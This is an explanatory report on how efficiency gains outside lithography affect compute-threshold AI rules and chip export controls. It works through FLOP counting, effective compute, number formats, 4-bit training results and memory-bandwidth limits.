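# Efficiency gains outside lithography and the durability of compute-based AI regulation

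## What compute-based rules count and what they leave out

Compute-based AI regulation uses the amount of computation behind an AI model, or the speed of the chips that supply it, to decide what a law covers. It takes two main forms. Some laws place duties on the developer of any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The best-known threshold, in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, is 10^25 operations. Export controls, mainly American, restrict the sale abroad of chips that calculate faster than a set rate. Both forms rest on the assumption that a developer who wants a more capable model needs more computation, and therefore more or better chips.

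Since about 2010 that has mostly been true. But the amount of computation a chip can deliver, and the capability that a given amount of computation produces, keep changing. Chip designers get more operations out of the same number of transistors, engineers keep a larger part of each chip busy, and researchers find training methods that reach the same result in fewer operations. None of these gains requires smaller transistors. How much each one matters for the rules depends on where it enters the arithmetic linking chips to capability, which is set out in full below.

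### Counting operations

An operation here is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI training mostly uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s would be the speedometer reading. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

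Training compute is the total for a whole training run. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes a piece of data and makes a prediction, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, over and over. For a language model each parameter costs roughly two operations on the way to the prediction and four more on the way back, for every token (a word or fragment of a word) of training text. That gives a rule of thumb for training compute, C:

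C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule is crude, but it works. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the total at 4.06 × 10^25 using a detailed count, about 7% more.

The same total can come from the hardware side:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

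The European Commission (2025) gives developers both formulas in its guidelines on the AI Act. The second matters more here because an efficiency gain can change any of its terms. Peak speed depends on the chip and on the number format (how many bits the chip uses to store each number). Nvidia's H100, which was widely used in 2023 and 2024, peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and at about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Large runs usually last two to four months.

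Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilization for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

This run crosses the EU threshold on day 29 and ends at three times that amount of compute. It is not especially large. Meta used 16,384 H100s for the Llama model above, and xAI had 100,000 in one cluster by July 2024.

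If the developer switches to a format with twice the peak speed and changes nothing else, the count doubles to 6.2 × 10^25 on the same chips in the same 90 days. The Commission's guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. This would make little sense if low-precision operations contributed much less to training, but so far the loss looks small. Erben and colleagues note that, for an equal number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers does only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. How low precision can go before the loss becomes large is an engineering question.

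Faster chips do not by themselves increase the number of operations in a training run. By the rule of thumb, that number is about 6 times the model's parameters times its training tokens, so a developer who has chosen a model size and a dataset has also roughly fixed the number of operations. Chips that are twice as fast will finish the same run in 45 days instead of 90. The count goes up only if the developer spends the saved time on a bigger run, which developers usually do.

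### Effective compute

Algorithms enter somewhere else. Suppose researchers find a training method that reaches the same performance as an older one with a quarter of the operations. (The factor of four is only for illustration.) The research group Epoch AI multiplies this kind of gain by training compute to get effective compute, E:

E = algorithmic efficiency × C

Effective compute, E, is the number of operations the older method would have needed to reach the same performance. A developer with the new method and the cluster from the example has two options. Running the cluster for the full 90 days produces a better model, raising E to about 1.2 × 10^26 while C stays at 3.1 × 10^25. Stopping as soon as the new model matches the old one keeps E at 3.1 × 10^25 but reduces C to 7.8 × 10^24. This second model falls below the EU threshold, although it is exactly as capable as the old one, which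 used three times the threshold amount.

E would be hard to use in law because nobody can measure it directly on a machine. It is defined only relative to a named older method and a chosen measure of performance, as in Heim and Koessler's example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss". Test loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. It improves smoothly as compute grows, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do in the world. Scores on practical tasks are a better guide, but they sometimes jump without warning. Researchers have not agreed on which to use, or on whether to measure before or after the final rounds of training. Epoch AI points out that the gain can also depend on the size of the training run, so a factor from small experiments may be wrong for a large model. Some gains credited to better algorithms actually come from better data.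 Heim and Koessler think effective compute is promising but recommend that regulators not use it yet. The pace of improvement is also disputed. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Training compute also misses part of what happens after the main training run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from this later stage, when developers refine a model for particular tasks and let it use more computation to work out an answer. Some of that refinement counts as training compute, depending on how a law defines the term, but it adds little compute relative to the improvement it produces. Heim and Koessler put the benefit of such enhancements at up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, at a time when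 fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the operations. The share has grown since; Erben and colleagues cite roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025. The operations a model performs while answering its users are not training compute.

### What lithography and factories contribute

Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Finer patterns fit more transistors, and so more arithmetic units, into the same area, which raises a chip's peak speed. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The industry labels each manufacturing generation as a process node, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. These labels once gave the size of the chip's smallest features. They no longer do, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

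Fab capacity, the amount of silicon that chip factories (fabs) can process in a given time, limits a different term of the formula, the number of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how few companies this part of the supply chain depends on. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces and which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The supply of these chips cannot grow quickly, however much buyers offer to pay.

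The number of chips has mattered more than the peak speed of each chip for the growth of training runs. From 2010 to 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Sastry and colleagues attribute the difference to developers spending more and building larger clusters. A country without the best lithography therefore has trouble matching peak chip speed, and very likely more trouble getting enough chips. Efficiency gains outside lithography offer ways around both problems.

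### Why regulators chose compute

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they have been published. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. By contrast, chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them, their owner can refuse to let others use them, and capacity used by one person is unavailable to others. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. By the figures Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems, the 10,000 chips in the example would draw about 13 megawatts, before cooling and networking. Few companies design and make advanced chips, so a government that wants to control the flow of chips only has to deal with those firms.

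Compute also suits rules about models because it can be estimated before training starts. A developer has to book thousands of chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take, whereas capability can't be tested until there is a model. Heim and Koessler observe that a cloud company renting out the chips can also check the count without seeing the model's design or training data. At the $1.80 per hour they assume for an H100, a price they call optimistic, the run in the example would cost about $39 million in computing alone. A high enough threshold therefore would not cover university groups and most start-ups.

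Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Using it as one means inferring loss from training compute, capability from loss, and risk from capability, and each inference is imperfect. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" and want it used only as a first filter to pick out models worth testing properly. Other researchers doubt even that. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that developers cannot dodge a threshold at will, because cutting operations with a given algorithm makes the model worse, and that algorithms improve gradually. The first point is strong. The second is weaker than it sounds, because even at the low end of the estimates, algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, which compounds to a factor of nine in two years.

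### Two kinds of rule, and the question for each

A training-compute threshold is a value of C, applied to one model at a time. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office.

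Chip controls apply before a model exists. The United States restricts exports of AI chips above certain performance levels, defined mainly by peak speed and bit length, and of the machines that make advanced chips. These controls act on the first two terms of the formula, the number of chips and their peak speed. Limiting those is supposed to limit the largest training run that developers in the target country can manage, and therefore the capability of their models.

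In both cases the government counts one thing because it cares about another. The question to ask of every efficiency gain is therefore whether it changes the number the rule counts, the capability the rule is concerned with, or both. For thresholds, the running example already gives a first answer:

| Change to the example run | Operations counted (C) | Effective compute (E) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
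| Number format with twice the peak speed | 6.2 × 10^25 | up to 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Utilization up from 40% to 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Algorithm four times as efficient, same 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Algorithm four times as efficient, same capability as before | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

As hardware improves, more developers will reach 10^25 operations and regulators will have more filings to review, but a model at that threshold will be about as capable as before. Heim and Koessler criticize the AI Act on this point, because it lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend its threshold. They suspect that the second reason reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper or faster operations change who can reach the threshold but not how capable a model trained with that much compute is. Of the gains in the table, only the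 algorithmic ones change how much capability a given number of operations produces.

Compute thresholds and chip export controls count different efficiency gains. Better utilization increases C, so a threshold counts it, but it doesn't change a chip's peak speed, so an export rule based on peak speed does not. Neither rule counts a better algorithm. *The Closing Window* argues that as algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold while dangerous training runs moved to clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and that governing AI through compute would probably stop being feasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough for such a run.

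## Chip design and number formats

Chip designers can greatly raise a processor's peak speed without smaller transistors. TSMC made Nvidia's P100 (2016) and Quadro RTX 8000 (2018) with the same generation of its manufacturing process (16 nm, and a refined version sold as 12 nm). In a 2023 conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, listed the P100's peak speed as 21 trillion operations per second and the RTX 8000's as 261 trillion, a twelvefold gain in about two years. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the newer processor was only about 1.5 times as fast, according to Epoch AI's table of chips. Most of the twelvefold gain came from new circuits for multiplying matrices and from using shorter numbers.

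### More arithmetic per instruction

Besides doing arithmetic, a processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and to collect the numbers to work on. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, using figures for an old 45 nm process. One 16-bit multiplication with an addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. This limits speed because a chip can only get rid of so much heat, and energy that goes to overhead is not available for arithmetic. An H100 already draws 700 watts.

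Designers can reduce the overhead per operation by having each instruction do more. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which repeat the same multiply-and-add step over large blocks of numbers, so a single instruction can be built to handle a whole block. Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, in the V100 of 2017. The first tensor cores multiplied 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Dally gives 110 picojoules for the arithmetic in such an instruction. The overhead is still about 30 picojoules, but that adds only about a quarter to the energy used for arithmetic, and less than a fifth in the later 8-bit version. The total energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a factor of 14. The matrix unit also reduces data movement, since it uses each number it loads in four multiplications.

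Structured sparsity speeds up computation by skipping weights (a network's parameters) that are zero. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero and contribute little. Since the A100 in 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip the zeros in a matrix where two of every four neighboring weights are exactly zero. This doubles the peak speed, which Dally lists for the H100 as about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity and 4,000 trillion with it. To benefit, a developer has to remove half the weights in that pattern without damaging the model. This is easier once training has shown which weights matter, so the lower figure is safer to use for training runs.

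### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

Dally's talk is best known for its breakdown of how far Nvidia's chips had come in ten years. In 2012 the K20X peaked at 3.94 trillion operations per second. The H100 reached 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. He divided the gain like this:

| Source of the gain | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats (from 32-bit to 16-bit and 8-bit) | 16 |
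| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process (from 28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 |

The factors multiply to 1,000. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's website, Merritt gives the same breakdown and stresses how little of the gain came from the manufacturing process.

The thousandfold figure describes inference, the running of finished models, and compares each chip in its fastest format, which is 32-bit numbers for the K20X and 8-bit numbers with sparsity for the H100. In training without sparsity, an H100 reaches about 250 times the K20X's 32-bit speed with 16-bit numbers and about 500 times with 8-bit numbers.

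Dally's factor of 2.5 for process probably understates what manufacturing contributed. In Epoch AI's table, plain 32-bit speed rose 17-fold, from 3.9 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 67 trillion on the H100, without help from shorter numbers, tensor cores or sparsity. Those three account for the rest of the thousandfold gain. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 AI chips, puts the H100's 8-bit tensor speed at about 30 times its 32-bit speed, and sparsity doubles that. Multiplying 17 by 30 by 2 gives about 1,000. The factor of 17 covers finer transistors, larger chips, higher power and general improvements in design. Dally's slides don't show how he derived his 2.5, so it is hard to say what he left out.

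Formats, matrix instructions and sparsity therefore contributed between 60-fold, on Epoch AI's data, and 400-fold, on Dally's. Even the lower figure is more than the 17-fold gain in plain arithmetic. But this contribution also depended partly on smaller transistors, because the H100's tensor cores would not have fitted on a 28 nm chip of the same size.

### What the trend figures mix together

Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and that 32-bit performance has followed a similar trend. It attributes this growth both to manufacturing, including higher transistor counts, and to designs specialized for AI, so the 36% figure does not isolate progress outside lithography.

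The step from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is a cleaner measure, because Epoch AI compares the two on the same chip, so the manufacturing process is the same. The 2023 study estimates a roughly tenfold gain from limited data, with an average of about 8 and a high of 15 on the H100. On tensor cores, 8-bit integers averaged about 13 times the 32-bit speed, and 4-bit integers about 18 times. Epoch AI equates these steps with three to nine years of progress at the historical rate of growth in 32-bit speed. Shorter numbers alone do not account for most of the tenfold gain, because the same chips also gained matrix instructions, data compression and a simpler path for data into the matrix units. The step does not repeat, because tensor cores can be added to a chip for the first time only once.

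Energy efficiency has grown more slowly than speed, so newer chips are faster partly because they use more power. In the same study, 32-bit operations per second per watt doubled every three years, again through improvements in both manufacturing process and chip design.

Epoch AI compares the P100 with Nvidia's GB300 of 2025, which costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. "Performance" here is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, the same measure (TPP) that US export controls use, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves it unchanged. The performance gain is about 120-fold if only 16-bit operations are counted, and about 700-fold if the GB300's 4-bit operations are treated as equal to the P100's 16-bit ones.

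| Figure | Size | What it mixes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | up 36% a year | process and design |
| 32-bit to 16-bit tensor operations | about 10×, once | design only |
| Energy efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic | doubles every 3 years | process and design |
| P100 to GB300, speed times bit length | about 200× | process, design and more silicon per processor |
| P100 to GB300, the same per dollar | about 37× | all of that, plus pricing |
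| Average performance per dollar of chips sold since 2023 | up 49% a year | all of that, plus which chips buyers choose |

Performance per dollar has grown the least steadily of these measures. It barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%. Google's TPU v6e looks about 2.5 times as cost-effective as the GB300 in this data, but part of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays to have them made.

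### How a number fits into a few bits

A floating-point number has three parts: a one-bit sign, an exponent that sets the number's rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds its digits. Six, for example, is 1.5 × 2², where the exponent supplies the 2² and the mantissa supplies the .5. The leading 1 needs no storage because every number has it, apart from zero and the very smallest values. More exponent bits extend the range of sizes a format can hold, and more mantissa bits make each number more precise.

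| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Bit pairs to multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 1 | 8 | 23 | 24 × 24 = 576 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The last column shows why multiplying short numbers takes so little circuit area and energy. A multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding up the results. With binary digits, the circuit needs one small element for each pair of bits, so its area grows with the square of the mantissa's length (counting the leading 1). By this rule, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier should be 4.8 times as large as a 16-bit one. Dally gives areas of 7,700 and 1,640 square micrometers on a 45 nm process, a ratio of 4.7,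 and the energy per multiplication falls from 3.7 to 1.1 picojoules. An integer adder shrinks only in proportion to its length. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about four times smaller, while an integer multiplier becomes twelve times smaller.

Using fewer bits per number improves a whole chip less than it improves the chip's multipliers. The wires and storage for the numbers shrink only in proportion to the bits, and the circuits that add up the products keep working at higher precision so that small errors do not accumulate. Halving the bits has usually doubled the speed. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the GB200 at twice its 16-bit speed in 8-bit formats and four times in 4-bit formats. A 6-bit format runs no faster than an 8-bit one. The GB300 has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200 but reaches six times that speed in 4-bit formats, so designers can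 still favor one format over another when designing a chip.

### Block scaling

The four-bit E2M1 format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. The numbers inside a neural network don't fit that range by themselves, so software first divides them by a scale factor. Each small block of neighboring numbers shares one scale factor, which the chip stores beside them and multiplies back in after the calculation. The usual scale factor turns the largest number in the block into 6.

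Take a block of four values: 0.11, −0.48, 0.95 and 2.4. The largest is 2.4, so the scale is 2.4 / 6 = 0.4.

| Original value | Divided by 0.4 | Nearest 4-bit value | Value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.48 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.375 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |

The largest value is unchanged, two others are off by about a sixth, and the smallest nearly doubles. One network contains billions of such errors. They mostly cancel out if they are small and evenly balanced between too high and too low, and 4-bit training methods are designed largely to keep them that way.

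The two main 4-bit formats differ in how they scale numbers. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and requires scale factors that are powers of two. In the example, the scale would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.5, which turns the four values into 0, −0.5, 1 and 2. The smallest value is rounded to zero and the largest shrinks by a sixth. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale as an 8-bit floating-point number, so the scale can be much closer to 0.4. It also applies a 32-bit scale to the whole matrix. Counting the block scales, NVFP4 takes only slightly more memory, at 4.5 bits per number compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

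Outliers cause the most error. If the 2.4 in the example were 24, the scale would be 4, and the other three values would all round to zero. Smaller blocks help, since an outlier then affects fewer values. Nvidia's study also passes some of the numbers through a random Hadamard transform, a reversible step that spreads an outlier over its neighbors. In its simplest form, it turns a block of 24, 0, 0, 0 into 12, 12, 12, 12, which the format can represent exactly. The transform applies to both sides of the multiplication, so the result stays the same apart from rounding.

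Another technique, stochastic rounding, avoids rounding errors that are biased in one direction. If the closest available values are −1 and −1.5, rounding to the nearest value always turns −1.2 into −1. Stochastic rounding picks −1 with a probability of 60% and −1.5 with a probability of 40%, so the average is still −1.2. Nvidia uses it for the gradients, the numbers that tell the training algorithm how to adjust each weight, and found it essential for training its 12-billion-parameter model.

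### How well low-precision training works

Training in 8-bit numbers is now common enough that Nvidia used it as the baseline for testing 4-bit training. It trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and trained the same model in 8-bit numbers for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. The two models' test scores were nearly the same except in coding. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. In coding, the 4-bit model scored 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a gap that Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

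That study also compared the two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so at that scale, making up for one percentage point of added loss takes roughly a third more training.

Later work has mostly reduced the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and, in one comparison, cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% by handling outliers better. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token. The gap was under 1% for the smaller model and under 0.6% for the larger one, which runs 8 billion parameters per token.

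The largest 4-bit training run that Nvidia has described is that of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The run took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the EU threshold, by the rule of thumb for training compute applied to active parameters only. There was no full 16-bit run for comparison, so Nvidia took copies of the model at three points in the run and trained each in 16-bit numbers for another 74 billion tokens. The gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions averaged less than 0.4%. This is an estimate, since a full 16-bit run might have outperformed the 4-bit model by more, though earlier work at Nvidia had found that such a switch closes most of the gap.

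| Source | Model | Training tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | under 1%, then about 1.5% (against 8-bit) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 1.5% (against 16-bit) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
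| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | under 0.4%, estimated |

None of these models used 4-bit numbers throughout. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best techniques from several earlier recipes but still had to keep the last 15% of the network in 16-bit form. When they put every layer into 4 bits, training of their 8-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not stabilize until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short experiments on small models are therefore poor evidence about 4-bit training at full scale.

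*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens, and lists which parts Nvidia kept at more than 4 bits and why. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network in 16-bit form for stability, along with the model's few attention layers, which let it relate distant parts of a text. It put one type of layer in 8 bits because too many of that layer's values had rounded to zero in 4. Even so, by the end of training, 7% of all parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a smaller test, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as 16-bit training, and the number returned to normal when Nvidia switched the model to 16 bits.

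The Ultra run shows how little room there can be for savings elsewhere. To speed up communication between chips, Nvidia summed the gradients for the model's output layer in 16 bits instead of 32. After about 8 trillion tokens the loss rose sharply, and the team had to go back to an earlier copy of the model and restore the 32-bit sums. Training broke down again at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to 16 bits did not fix the problem, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause. Nvidia never found the cause, and it shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

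Running a finished model in 4 bits is less demanding than training one in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of released models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the score fell from 51.8% in 16 bits to 51.3% in 4 bits. It fell more on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, from 24.4% to 22.1%, while a few other scores rose.

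### Scaling laws for precision

Individual runs show that 4-bit training can work. Whether it is the best use of a given budget is a different question, and researchers have tried to answer it with scaling laws, formulas that predict loss from model size and data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted the first widely used ones for precision to 465 small training runs. In their formula, lower precision acts like a smaller model. A model with N parameters stored in P bits behaves as if it had only

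N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. Similar factors apply to the other numbers in the calculation. At 16 bits the expression in brackets is almost 1, so removing a few bits costs next to nothing. At 3 or 4 bits each further bit takes away a large part of the model.

If the cost of training is proportional to parameters × tokens × bits, the best precision for a given budget and amount of data is the one that gives the most effective parameters per bit. This does not depend on the budget, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the best precision is generally the same for small and large runs. They suggest that both the older practice of training in 16 bits and a push below 4 bits may be wasteful. Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters, and their experiments mostly used integer formats, whereas the chips discussed here train in floating-point formats.

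*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and several universities, examines floating-point training using 366 runs. Exponent bits mattered slightly more than mantissa bits. The penalty for low precision grows with the logarithm of the block size, so reducing blocks from 32 to 16 numbers cuts it by a fifth, which is consistent with NVFP4's advantage over MXFP4. The penalty also grows with the amount of training data and, eventually, more data makes a low-precision model worse. The study estimates that 4 to 8 bits gives the best trade-off between cost and performance over a wide range of budgets.

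A newer scaling law is less favorable to 4 bits at large scale. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the error never goes away, however large the model or the dataset. They give the example of a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25 but which must be rounded to 0 or 1. Training repeatedly pushes the underlying number up until it rounds to 1, then back down. The rounded weight is 1 a quarter of the time, and its average error stays at three times the lowest achievable level. Other sources of error shrink as training grows, so the persistent part matters more and the best precision rises with the compute budget. If 4-bit arithmetic runs at three times 16-bit speed and 8-bit at 1.8 times, their law favors using 8 bits for the whole calculation in training runs above roughly 5 × 10^22 operations.

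That is far below the size of today's large runs, and about a hundredth of the compute in Nemotron 3 Ultra. The two results do not strictly contradict each other. Nvidia showed that 4-bit training at that size is stable and loses little, which leaves open whether an 8-bit run at the same cost would have done better. Kim and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most 0.9 billion parameters and budgets of around 2 × 10^20 operations, so they are extrapolating a long way. The gaps Nvidia measured also got smaller as its models grew. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) raises a theoretical objection to the law. It analyzes a simplified training process with stochastic rounding mathematically and finds that low precision need not create a floor under the error, although the error may fall more slowly as compute grows. Kim and colleagues' law fits measured losses better, but only a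 matched pair of large runs in 4 and 8 bits could settle the question.

### Why the gain is finite

Going from 32 bits to 4 shortened each number by seven-eighths. Another halving would leave 2 bits, which can represent only four values. Some researchers have trained models whose weights take only two or three values, but Kumar and colleagues point out that shortening the weights alone saves no training computation, since the chip still multiplies them at the higher precision of the other numbers. Simplifying the multiplier further would also save little. In the 4-bit format it combines only four pairs of bits, so moving data and adding up results account for more of the work, and those parts shrink slowly or not at all.

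The other design gains are also close to their limits. Instruction overhead already uses less than a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic, so removing all of it would save less than a fifth of the total. Dally was more hopeful in 2023. He proposed storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, and exploiting more zeros than the current two in four. He also proposed a separate scale for each small group of numbers, which has since reached the market in block-scaled formats. These ideas could bring further gains, but none of his proposals obviously offers another factor of 16.

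The layers that need higher precision also limit the speedup. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in 16 bits and the other 85% runs four times as fast, as on a GB200, the whole calculation takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of the original time, a speedup of 2.8 instead of 4. On a GB300, where the 85% runs six times as fast, the speedup is 3.4. Training entirely in 8 bits would already give a speedup of about 2, so going from 8 bits to 4 adds a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 before accounting for the higher loss. If making up each percentage point of loss takes roughly a third more training, a gap of 0.4% to 0.8% would reduce that factor to between about 1.1 and 1.5.

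A speedup of 2.8 would raise the operation count for the previous section's 10,000-chip training run from 3.1 × 10^25 to about 8.6 × 10^25 under the EU's counting method. Effective compute would rise somewhat less because of the higher loss.

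## Packaging, memory and connections between chips

A chip reaches its peak speed only while its multipliers have numbers to work on. Those numbers come from memory, which usually sits on separate chips, and in a large system they often come from another processor. If they arrive too slowly, the multipliers sit idle. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide for customers, warns that memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, can hold back a chip with impressive advertised operations per second. Better packaging, faster memory and better links between chips reduce this idle time without changing the multipliers.

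### The roofline rule

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson, computer scientists at Berkeley, published a simple rule in 2009 for how fast a program can run on a given chip:

attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it fetches from memory. A program that reuses its data many times can run at the chip's peak speed, while one that uses each number only once is limited by how fast memory can supply data. A graph of maximum speed against operations per byte slopes upward and then flattens, like the outline of a roof, which is why it is called a roofline.

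SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 8 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. At those rates, a program has to do 1,125 operations (9,000 ÷ 8) for each byte it moves to or from memory to keep the chip fully busy.

Training does this easily because it handles thousands of tokens at once, so the chip uses each weight it fetches in thousands of multiplications. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations. With 4 bits for each number in the inputs and 16 bits for each number in the result, the three matrices take up about 200 million bytes, so the chip does roughly 5,500 operations per byte.

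A language model can read a whole prompt in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch every active weight again for each token. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does four operations per byte fetched. Serving several users together raises this ratio, because one fetch of the weights then produces a token for each of them.

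| Task on a B200 | Operations per byte | Attainable speed (trillion per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, large matrices | about 5,500 | 9,000 | 100% |
| Generating for one user | 4 | 32 | 0.4% |
| Generating for 64 users at once | 256 | 2,048 | 23% |

At peak speed, the chip could in theory generate 64,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. But the weights take up 35 billion bytes, and the chip can read them only about 230 times a second, which limits a single user to about 230 tokens per second. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by Wing, an investor, describes a similar gap for less extreme number formats. Small-batch generation performs one or two operations per byte read, on chips designed to perform two or three hundred.

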